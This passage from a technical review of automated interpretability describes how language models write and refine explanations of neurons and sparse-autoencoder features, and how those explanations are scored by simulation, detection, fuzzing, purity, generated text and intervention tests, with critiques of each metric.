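Here s_max is the ceiling, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. If b were 0.5, for example, four candidates would leave half the gap to the ceiling that one candidate leaves, and sixteen would leave a quarter. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50, so researchers can estimate in advance whether further sampling is worth the money. Distillation also raised the ceiling. The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match the distilled version with 50.

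The automated explanations also scored higher than human ones. They averaged 0.61 on 100 neurons, against 0.55 for explanations by one of the researchers, whose descriptions had consistently scored highest in a trial with four people. The machine's explanation scored higher on 75 of the neurons, partly because the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron while the person wrote about three. The simulator had also learned from explanations by a similar explainer. When a prompted Llama 70B did the scoring instead, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine's explanation scored higher on 65 neurons. The automated explanations seem to be about as good as a careful person's, and each costs a few cents and saves three or four minutes of work.

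The score of 0.61 is hard to compare with the 0.15 that Bills and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL, because the subject model, the scorer and the text all differed. Choosing the winner and reporting its score on the same excerpts also inflates the result, but only by about 0.04 on average.

A more serious problem is that choosing from more candidates increases the effect of any flaw in the score. Each test set contained 20 of the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly and only five random ones, so it favoured broad explanations, as the tests on GPT-2 XL had. Choi and colleagues noticed this when they used the database, because some neurons with a label about the Bible were active on unrelated text. They concluded that practical uses need a score that gives more weight to precision. They also warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that make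 no sense to a person. Selecting the best of 25 explanations would then favour those that score well because of such links.

### Explainers that run experiments

Even an explainer that writes many candidate explanations works from excerpts chosen for it. Since 2024, researchers have built agents, which are language models that can call tools and use the results to decide what to do next. An agent can write its own test inputs, run them through the subject model and read the unit's activation.

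MAIA, a 2024 agent for image models, is the usual reference point. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that handles both images and text, plans experiments on part of another network and combines tools to carry them out. Some tools find images that strongly activate a unit, and others create new images. The agent looks at the results, revises its explanation and designs the next experiment. If a unit's top images all show dogs on leashes, the agent could generate one image of a dog without a leash and another of a leash without a dog, then compare the activations to see which matters. It can use the same procedure to look for conditions in which a model fails.

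SAGE applies this approach to sparse autoencoder features. GPT-5 plays every role in a loop:

1. It reads ten top exemplars and writes four rival explanations. The prompt requires at least one of them to be about what should not activate the feature.
2. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the explanation is right.
3. The subject model processes the sentence, and GPT-5 sees the feature's true activation.
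4. GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence.
5. When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 reviews the evidence. It can ask for more tests before it combines the accepted explanations into a final description.

The tests often narrow an explanation. Neuronpedia's method described one feature of the model Qwen3-4B as English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, so it narrowed the explanation to "can't". The standard method had linked a feature of Gemma 2 2B to the coordination of parallel programs. SAGE's tests confirmed that this feature responds to locks in Python, C++ and Java code, but a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door did not activate it.

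Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-prompt method on ten features in each of four layers of three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same exemplars. To test generative accuracy, a model wrote sentences from the explanation alone, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half the strength of the top exemplar. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The simulation scores differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

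The two gains probably differ because SAGE's loop consists of writing sentences that should activate the feature, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy tests. That measure also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responds to "can't" and to several unrelated words, an explanation that mentions only "can't" can still get a perfect score. The simulation score is therefore the fairer measure of how much SAGE improves on a single prompt. That improvement was small, and the estimate comes from only 120 features.

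SAGE's explanations can also be hard to read. One describes a feature as an "m-final subword detector" and then ranks the vowels that may come before the "m". This might predict the feature well but is little use to someone searching for a concept.

Each turn uses about 26,500 tokens, so a feature that took four turns would need about 106,000. Choi and colleagues used close to that many for all 50 candidates for one neuron, but with a much smaller model that costs less per token.

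#### Matched controls

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. The system ranks rival explanations on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and an agent then revises each explanation based on where it did worst. For one feature, the single-prompt explanation was expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and every revision added that the text was informal French. An explainer that concentrates on the subject of the excerpts might easily overlook their language, but testing the explanation on an English text about the same subject would reveal the mistake.

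They report that a revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates partly reflect chance, because up to four revisions competed against each original. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would win 80% of the time. Revisions of the same explanation tend to resemble each other, which would lower the chance rate, perhaps to not much more than 50%. Only the Claude result is above 80%, and it comes from 60 features. The individual cases are better evidence that the loop corrects real mistakes. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, so a short loop may be enough.

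This system can also select which features to explain. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, it compares how thousands of features activate on Spanish prompts and on other prompts, and keeps those with a large and statistically reliable difference. A language model then screens these candidates and discards at least 96% of them. Most pipelines are designed for someone who already knows which unit to look at, but people rarely know this when a dictionary has a million features.

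### Trying to refute an explanation

An agent may keep testing examples that confirm its current explanation. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (George Ma, Samuel Pfrommer and Somayeh Sojoudi, NeurIPS 2025) designs its tests mainly to refute explanations. For this reason, its negative examples, which are sentences that don't activate the feature, closely resemble the sentences that do.

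Each explanation also consists of separate components instead of a single phrase, and the explainer revises it along several branches to try different corrections. The components should help because a long phrase can be partly right, and a single score doesn't show which part to change. Ma and colleagues report that both the format and the branching search improved the explanations. Using their similar negatives, they also found that existing methods tend to write explanations that are too broad.

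In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free text with a small formal language for describing features. Their descriptions were as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent. With free text, different explainers often describe the same feature in different ways, and it can be hard to tell whether they disagree. A fixed language also lets researchers measure how complex the descriptions are in each layer. In user studies, these descriptions helped people understand what a feature responds to.

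Attempts at refutation can also undermine claims about whole groups of features. Researchers sometimes look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. But a feature that responds only to words like "first" and "therefore", which are common in such solutions, would also pass this test. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) suggests why this might happen. Reasoning can take many forms in text, but the words that accompany it vary little, so an autoencoder that has to use few features may capture those words and lose the rest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, from the same project, describes rewording the texts that most strongly activated a supposed reasoning feature. Some paraphrases suppressed the feature even though they kept the reasoning. The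 original texts alone would have given an explainer no evidence against the label "reasoning".

### Several explanations for one unit

Sometimes revision can't fix an explanation because the unit is polysemantic. The agent that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built reports a unit as polysemantic when explanations with different meanings score about equally well. For one feature, an explanation about code and equations scored about as well as one about medical research, and no revision scored higher than either, so the agent flagged the feature and kept both explanations.

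*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) normally produces a set of explanations for each neuron. GPT-4o first writes long descriptions of the neuron's top exemplars that include every plausible pattern. It then splits these descriptions into single conditions, each a sentence of the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model turns these sentences into vectors, a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes a separate explanation. GPT-4o then revises each explanation in up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones, which a fine-tuned simulator scores.

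On three models, the final stage raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.51. These gains are relative to the same system before the final stage, so they don't show how much better NeuronScope is than a single prompt. They also don't show that feedback was responsible, because the final stage picks the best of up to 40 new candidates, and the power law that Choi and colleagues found predicts some improvement from that alone.

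It is also doubtful that each explanation corresponds to a separate meaning. Liu and colleagues found about five explanations per neuron in Llama and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. But the algorithm groups sentences that GPT-4o wrote rather than the excerpts that activated the neuron, so a wordy description can produce extra "meanings". For example, the method of Choi and colleagues describes one Llama neuron as responding to American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives three explanations for the same neuron: the word "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and the name of any populated place in the world. These are the same idea at three levels of generality, and the broadest includes many places that may not activate the neuron.

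The method also takes a lot of compute. It produces five explanations per neuron and may try up to 40 candidates for each, so it may have to write and score 200 candidates per neuron. That is four times as many as Choi and colleagues used, and the explainer is larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical to run the method on every neuron in a large model.

The reverse problem, which McCann (2026) describes in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, is that many different features may fit the same description. If fifty features are all labeled "legal text", the label may be accurate for each one without showing how they differ. Methods that improve one explanation at a time are not designed to correct this.

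### Pipelines in use in 2026

Despite these developments, simple pipelines remain in everyday use. A Neuronpedia page from 2026 explains one feature of Gemma 2 2B with a single word, "trees". Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast Google model, wrote the explanation using a method called "np_max-act", which, judging by its name, relies on the examples that activate the feature most strongly. The page shows no score. Visitors can request a new explanation from a choice of models that includes Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. The examples come from 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues used five times as much text and still found no activations for 15% of the features in their large dictionaries, so rare features may have few examples or none.

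Researchers who want to explain their own autoencoders can use Delphi, the library Paulo and colleagues released with their study. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes an agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, that works with Delphi. The agent can test sentences close to the boundary of an explanation, sample examples from the whole activation range, and check which words a feature makes more likely. It can also request a score for a draft explanation and then revise the draft. The same model produced both the explanations and the evaluations, for features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

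Cost is the most likely reason that agents have not replaced single prompts. At SAGE's rate of 26,500 tokens per turn, explaining a million features in four turns each would take about 106 billion tokens, whereas Paulo and colleagues' pipeline would explain them for $200. A sensible compromise would be to label every feature cheaply and use an agent only for the few that matter to a particular investigation.

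## Scoring an explanation by classification

By 2024, writing explanations for a million features cost a few hundred dollars, but scoring them by simulation cost thousands. Paulo and colleagues therefore simplified the scoring task to predicting whether a feature is active at all, rather than how active it is on every token.

### Why a yes or no can be enough

A sparse autoencoder feature is zero on nearly every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that a predictor with two possible outputs could therefore capture most of the variance in the feature's activations. It would output zero when it predicts that the feature is inactive, and the feature's average non-zero activation otherwise.

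How well this works also depends on how much the non-zero activations vary. If a unit is active on a fraction p of tokens, and its activations there have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a perfect two-valued predictor accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 − p) μ² / [ (1 − p) μ² + σ² ]

If σ is half of μ, the share is 80% for a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 and 67% for a neuron that is active on half of all tokens. If σ equals μ, the sparse feature's share falls to 50%. The argument is therefore reasonable for features whose activations cluster around a typical level, and weaker for those with many faint activations and a few very strong ones.

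Treating an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier makes its errors easier to describe. An explanation that is too broad has low precision, because many of the excerpts it covers do not activate the feature. One that is too narrow has low recall, because it misses many excerpts that do.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five excerpts in random order, with no tokens marked. It outputs 1 for each excerpt in which it predicts the feature is active somewhere, and 0 for the others. Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts that activate the feature (positives), spread over its whole activation range, and 100 that don't (negatives).

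The score is the scorer's accuracy. Plain accuracy is misleading if the numbers of positives and negatives differ. EleutherAI first ran detection with 50 positives and 20 negatives per feature, so a scorer that always answered 1 would have been right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives with the accuracy on negatives, so that scorer would get 0.5, the same as random guessing.

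Detection doesn't require the scorer to find the active token. If a feature is active only on the word "hereby", the explanation "legal text" could still score well.

Fuzzing tests this missing part. The scorer reads excerpts with some tokens marked, and answers 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. One solved example in the prompt uses the earlier explanation about American football positions. Marks around "running backs" are correct, but marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on coaches are not. EleutherAI made 70 items for each feature, all from activating excerpts, marking the active tokens in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20. The score is calculated the same way as for detection.

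EleutherAI reports that in fuzzing, the scorer, Llama 3 70B, failed badly on the wrongly marked excerpts, even though the marks were random. Chen later found that the way researchers place the marks can give away the answer.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

Two other scores proposed by Paulo and colleagues need no written answers. For surprisal, the scorer is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It reads an excerpt x after the explanation z, and again after a stock description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". Researchers then calculate how much the explanation helped the model predict the excerpt:

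v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good explanation should help more on positives than on negatives. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive has a higher v than a random negative. With 100 of each there are 10,000 pairs, and if the positive has the higher v in 7,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Embedding scores treat the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns the explanation and all the excerpts into vectors. Researchers rank the excerpts by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the explanation's vector, and again compute the AUROC. An embedding model with 400 million parameters was enough, and one with 7 billion did not do much better.

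The table gives estimates by Paulo and colleagues for scoring each feature on 100 excerpts.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost for 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 |

Except for embedding, the costs assume Llama 70B is the scorer. Detection and fuzzing are cheaper than simulation mainly because the excerpts stay in plain text and each needs only one short answer. The faster kind of simulation also requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the best closed models did not offer. Using a smaller scorer also affects classification less than simulation. Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude's simulation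 scores were higher. Paulo and colleagues therefore think the fair comparison is between detection with Llama and simulation with Claude. The simulation would cost $31,500, over 50 times as much as the detection.

### Easy and hard negatives

Detection includes negatives, so it can in principle lower the score of an explanation that is too broad. Whether it does depends on which negatives it includes. Suppose the explanation "the word stop" is given for the unit that activates only on "stop" after "don't", and the test has ten positives and ten random negatives, none of which contains "stop". The scorer classifies all twenty examples correctly, so balanced accuracy, precision and recall are all 1.0 even though the explanation is too broad.

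If the negatives are instead ten excerpts that contain a bare "stop", such as "the bus stop was empty", the scorer answers yes to all twenty excerpts. It is right on every positive and wrong on every negative, so balanced accuracy is 0.5. Recall is still 1.0, but precision falls to 0.5.

An explanation that is too narrow makes the scorer miss positives. Suppose the unit also activates on "stop" after "won't", which accounts for half of the positives, but the explanation mentions only "don't". The scorer misses five of the ten positives and rejects all the negatives, so balanced accuracy is 0.75 with either set of negatives. Random negatives are therefore enough to reveal low recall, provided the positives are varied.

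Random negatives are poor at exposing low precision, even in large tests. Suppose a unit activates in one excerpt in 1,000, and another 1% of excerpts contain "stop" without activating it. A sample of 100 random negatives would include about one of these, so the explanation "the word stop" would get a balanced accuracy of about 0.995. But in a million excerpts, the explanation would cover 1,000 that activate the unit and 10,000 that do not, so its precision on ordinary text would be only 9%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random negatives cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context.

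The remedy is to include hard negatives, which are inactive excerpts that resemble the positives. Fuzzing doesn't supply them. Its wrong marks fall on words other than "stop", so the explanation "the word stop" would get a perfect fuzzing score too. Some researchers, including Ma and colleagues in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences similar to the activating ones. Others use the autoencoder itself. Features whose directions in the dictionary are nearly parallel often respond to related things, so a text that activates one of them is likely to be a hard case for the others. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, but did not fully account for texts that activate both features and so are not negatives.

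In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) took 100 random features from an autoencoder on each of eight models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B. They tested each feature on up to 50 positives, 50 random negatives and up to 50 hard negatives. A hard negative had to be an excerpt on which the tested feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, each wrote explanations and scored the other's. Excerpts were ranked by the scorer's relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

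Replacing random negatives with hard ones lowered the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.68 with Qwen as the explainer and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral, which removed roughly a third of the margin over guessing. Depending on the subject model, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.16 with Qwen and between 0.04 and 0.10 with Mistral. Differences between subject models also shrank. Qwen's explanations scored 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.75 for GPT-2 with random negatives, but 0.68 for both with hard negatives, so the gap with random negatives may not mean that Gemma's features are easier to explain.

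Some of the drop may come from the features rather than the explainer, because two features can be so alike that no short phrase separates them. McCann examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other feature. The experts labelled 101 of them "Plural nouns". If two features have the same label and activate on the same test texts, they must get the same detection score, however high it is.

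McCann proposes a discrimination score to catch this. Each test pair contains one text that activates the feature but not a similar feature, and one that activates only the similar feature. Given the explanation, the scorer rates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher rating. The explanation "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if it described both features equally well. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test would take 64 ratings per feature. That seems practical, but McCann has not run the test with a language model.

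Hard negatives should supplement random ones. In the example with ten bare "stop"s, "the word stop" scored the same as a random guess, although it correctly rules out about 99% of ordinary text. That explanation may satisfy a researcher who wants to find a feature, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to raise an alarm whenever the feature's supposed concept appears. Reporting the results on hard and random negatives separately lets readers judge whether the explanation suits their purpose.

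### Purity

Purity turns the test around. In detection, the explanation is used to predict activations. For purity, researchers treat the activations as a prediction of whether the concept in the explanation is present. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the scorer an explanation and a set of natural texts, some with strong activations and some with weaker ones. The scorer does not see the activations. It rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers drop the texts rated 1, rank the others by activation and compute the average precision:

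AP = Σ_j (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

Here the precision p_j is the share of the j highest-ranked texts that contain the concept, and the recall r_j is the share of all texts with the concept that are among those j. Suppose six texts remain, and the first, fourth and sixth contain the concept. Precision at those three ranks is 1, 2/4 and 3/6, and recall rises by a third each time, so the purity is 0.67. If the three texts with the concept had taken the top three ranks, the purity would be 1.

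Low purity often means that other things also activate the unit strongly. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that activates strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words. In detection, this would give low recall, because the explanation "each" would miss those other activations. Here the roles are reversed, so it gives low precision.

Dropping the middle rating makes sense because it is the least reliable. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as the larger GPT-4o for 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1.

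Puri and colleagues also measured the purity of Choi and colleagues' explanations of Llama's neurons, each of which had been chosen by its simulation score. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had slightly worse purity than the whole sample, so selecting for high simulation scores evidently did not favour neurons that respond to only one thing.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 600 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B in several ways and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.73 between detection and fuzzing, 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, detection and simulation rank two explanations in the same order about 65% of the time. For the other two pairs of scores, it is about 75%.

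Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. When most activations are zero, a simulator's success depends largely on identifying the few tokens with nonzero activations. Detection requires a judgment only about the excerpt as a whole. Some of the disagreement between fuzzing and detection scores is therefore informative. An explanation with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score probably names the right words but not the contexts in which they count. The reverse pattern suggests that the explanation identifies the right subject but the wrong words. Some of the disagreement must also be noise from the limited number of test items, and the correlations alone do not show how much.

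One explainer's small advantage over another on one score may therefore vanish or reverse on a different score. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one. For some guidance on which to choose, they had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 excerpts, on a four-point scale. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The correlations for surprisal and embedding were only 0.34 and 0.32. Embedding scores seem suitable only for a first pass that separates clearly bad explanations from the rest.

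None of these scores covers what a feature does to the model's output, for which Paulo and colleagues proposed a separate test, intervention scoring.

### The protocol in SAEBench

Researchers who design autoencoders use such scores to compare whole dictionaries. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight measures, including a version of detection, to over 200 autoencoders. For each autoencoder, they sampled 1,000 features that activate at least sometimes and ran 2 million tokens of text through the subject model. GPT-4o mini then explained each feature from excerpts with the active tokens marked. Some excerpts had the highest activations, and the rest were drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.

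The test for each feature has 14 excerpts in random order. Two are among those that activate the feature most strongly, two come from the weighted draw and ten are random. GPT-4o mini reads the explanation and the unmarked excerpts, then lists the excerpts it predicts will activate the feature. The score is accuracy, averaged over the features. Evaluating one autoencoder takes about nine minutes.

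These proportions inflate the scores. If none of the ten random excerpts activates the feature, a scorer that always answers no gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. One that finds only two of the four positives and makes no other mistakes gets 0.86, although its balanced accuracy is 0.75. A SAEBench score of 0.8 is therefore much less impressive than a balanced accuracy of 0.8. The negatives are also random, so the score rarely penalizes an overly broad explanation.

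With only four positives, a single feature's score is too coarse to reveal much about its explanation. The average over 1,000 features is steadier, but automated interpretability scores have often failed to distinguish between kinds of autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin also found that SAEBench's measures vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

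### Testing on generated text and images

Instead of searching a corpus for test cases, researchers can have a model write them. A 2023 method called SASC (Summarize and Score) does this for anything that assigns a number to a text, including a neuron or a small region of the brain in an fMRI scan. Atkinson and Feucht describe its score. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the researchers compare the unit's average response to them with its average response to other texts:

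score = [ mean f(matching texts) − mean f(other texts) ] / σ_f

Here f is the unit's response and σ_f is its standard deviation. A score of 1 means that texts written from the explanation raise the response by one standard deviation. In practice, the other texts come from a large general corpus.

*CoSy* does much the same for image models. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the explanation, and if the explanation is right, they should activate the unit more than ordinary images do. In the test for MAIA, the agent for image models, GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts for each of three competing explanations of a unit, half meant to activate the unit and half neutral. The researchers pooled all 42 prompts. For each explanation, a separate copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts most likely and the seven least likely to activate the unit if that explanation were true. Pooling is a useful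 precaution because the test of an explanation can then include prompts written for the other two and doesn't depend entirely on its own.

Generated texts can show that an explanation is too broad, even without hard negatives. Given only the explanation "the word stop", a model might write "The bus will stop here" and "Stop at the corner", and the unit would stay at zero on both. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was explained as just "belt". The explanation scored well on natural texts, including on purity, but texts generated from it did not reliably activate the feature. Their clarity score measures how well the feature's activations separate generated texts from texts without the concept. It is computed as |2 × AUROC − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The texts without the concept come from a natural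 corpus, because a model told to avoid a concept may write oddly.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labeled as being about instructions for web development. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature. It responds to code in Dart, a programming language, and texts written from a description that mentioned Dart activated it strongly. EleutherAI found similar failures when it had a model write ten sentences from each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. A significant fraction of the explanations did not produce sentences that activated the feature, though in some cases the model may have misread a good explanation.

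Like SAGE's measure of generative accuracy, these tests favour explanations that are too narrow. Even with a correct explanation, a model may keep writing the most obvious kind of example. Generated tests therefore work best alongside detection on positive examples drawn from the whole activation range.

### Scoring a feature without an explanation

All of these scores mix the quality of the explanation with the quality of the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate the two by leaving out the explanation. They also doubt that every understandable feature can be described in a short phrase. Someone may recognise what a set of excerpts has in common without being able to put it into words.

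The main test is intruder detection, adapted from a 2009 method for judging topic models. The evaluator sees five 32-token excerpts. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four excerpts, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The evaluator has to identify the intruder, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The feature's score is the evaluator's accuracy over many such sets.

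The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% when the four excerpts came from the top of the activation range. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the features in nearly the same order as the researchers' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but were usually a little lower. This is reassuring, because a model that found patterns people can't see would have scored higher. But the test needs a capable model, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

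As a faster alternative, Paulo and Belrose also tried example embedding scoring, in which a very small embedding model measures whether a new activating excerpt is more similar to other activating excerpts than to inactive ones. The scores were mostly close to chance, and their correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48. They suspect that the model attends to the whole excerpt and does not make use of the marks on the active tokens.

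A high intruder score shows that there is a pattern to explain, so if the feature's explanation does badly in detection, the problem is probably the explainer. But the score does not show how specific the pattern is. An intruder about gardening would be easy to pick out from four excerpts containing "don't stop", whether the feature responds only to "don't stop" or to every "stop".

In a variation on the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but the intruder activates it more strongly or weakly than the others. If most features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, the evaluator could do no better than guessing, which is right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating intruder among strongly activating excerpts 51% of the time, though it did no better than guessing when most of the excerpts were weakly activating. For many features, then, strong and weak activations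 come from visibly different text, but yes-or-no scoring counts both as "yes".

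## Testing explanations against known answers

An explanation can score well and still be wrong if the test text contains none of the cases where it fails. *DECODE* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoder features have no ground-truth explanations to check against, and that different explainers often contradict each other about the same feature. Some researchers have therefore built test inputs to catch errors, while others test explainers and scores on units whose function they already know.

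### Does the neuron activate on all and only the right text?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from those with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

They treat an explanation as the set of strings it refers to. "Years between 2000 and 2003" refers to "2000" and "2001", for example, but strictly also to "the year before 2002", so a test can only cover part of the set. The explanation is true if the neuron's activation is positive on every string in the set and on no others. To find strings that wrongly belong to the set, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To find strings that the explanation misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it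 fit the explanation. From these strings they computed precision, recall and a combination of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56. On average, about a third of the text that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation. Randomly chosen explanations had an F1 of zero.

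GPT-4 explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron activated about as strongly on words like "major" and "enormous". Another neuron, supposedly for days of the week, also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not activate on days without "on" before them. Most of the activations that the explanations missed were unrelated to them but shared a coherent theme, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

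F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide a correlation, so this is weaker evidence against simulation than it looks. Still, among these high-scoring explanations, a higher score did not indicate greater accuracy.

The two measures can differ, as they do for the neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Its simulation score will usually be perfect because "2001" is rare in random excerpts. Huang and colleagues draw test strings from the explanation itself, so about half would be "2001" and the precision would be 0.5.

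Huang and colleagues' test is strict because it counts even the faintest positive activation as a response, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest ones. This probably accounts for some of the low recall. The explanations can also be ambiguous. Over 30% contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of the test, but they doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for technical decisions and suggest using a formal language instead.

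These results are for one explainer and one subject model from 2019, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, but the same kinds of error still occur. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature whose published label is "third-person singular verbs" but which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

### Does the neuron carry the concept?

A neuron can respond to years without GPT-2 using it to work with years. To test for this, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, in which they copy a neuron's activation from one prompt into another. Given "The year after 2000 is", GPT-2 XL answers 2001. Given "The year after 2023 is", it answers 2024. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. In general, for a base prompt b and a source prompt s, the test is whether

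output(b, with a set to a(s)) = output(s)

where a is the neuron's activation. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which this holds.

The tasks covered numbers, verbs, places and a few other concepts that together appear in 27% of GPT-4's explanations. Each task used 256 prompt pairs, and GPT-2 XL could already solve it. Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons in a layer, or in several consecutive layers, by the scores of explanations that mentioned the concept, by how well the neurons' activations correlated with the concept's tokens, and at random. They then swapped the activations of the top-ranked neurons at the same time.

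Choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing by correlation worked much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So GPT-2 had neurons that carried these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations were little help in finding them.

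Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. A good explanation can therefore fail the single-neuron test too, and failure may just mean that many neurons carry each concept together. The comparison between rankings is more informative, at least for someone who wants to use explanations to decide which neurons to edit.

A feature's correlation with a model's output can be a poor guide to the effect of changing that feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tried to predict how switching off a feature would change the output. Predictions from a linear fit between the feature's activation and the output had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients. One reason is that an intervention can push activations in directions in which they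 never vary on ordinary prompts, so data from those prompts cannot show what will happen.

### Functions with known descriptions

Researchers can also test an explainer on something whose correct description they already know. Bills and colleagues wrote 19 "neuron puzzles" for this purpose, artificial activation patterns with known answers. Lee and colleagues used the puzzles to compare prompts, measuring the similarity between the embeddings of each explanation and the answer. Average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.87 for all prompts and both explainers, and with so few puzzles the differences were barely significant.

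*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions built to resemble parts of a neural network. About 1,000 take numbers and 1,000 take strings of letters. The rest use a language model, Vicuna, to simulate a unit of the network. For the concept "road transport", for example, Vicuna takes a word and returns its probability that the word belongs to the concept, which is 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and almost zero for "boat". Some functions respond to either of two unrelated concepts, like a polysemantic neuron. Others have exceptions, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined".

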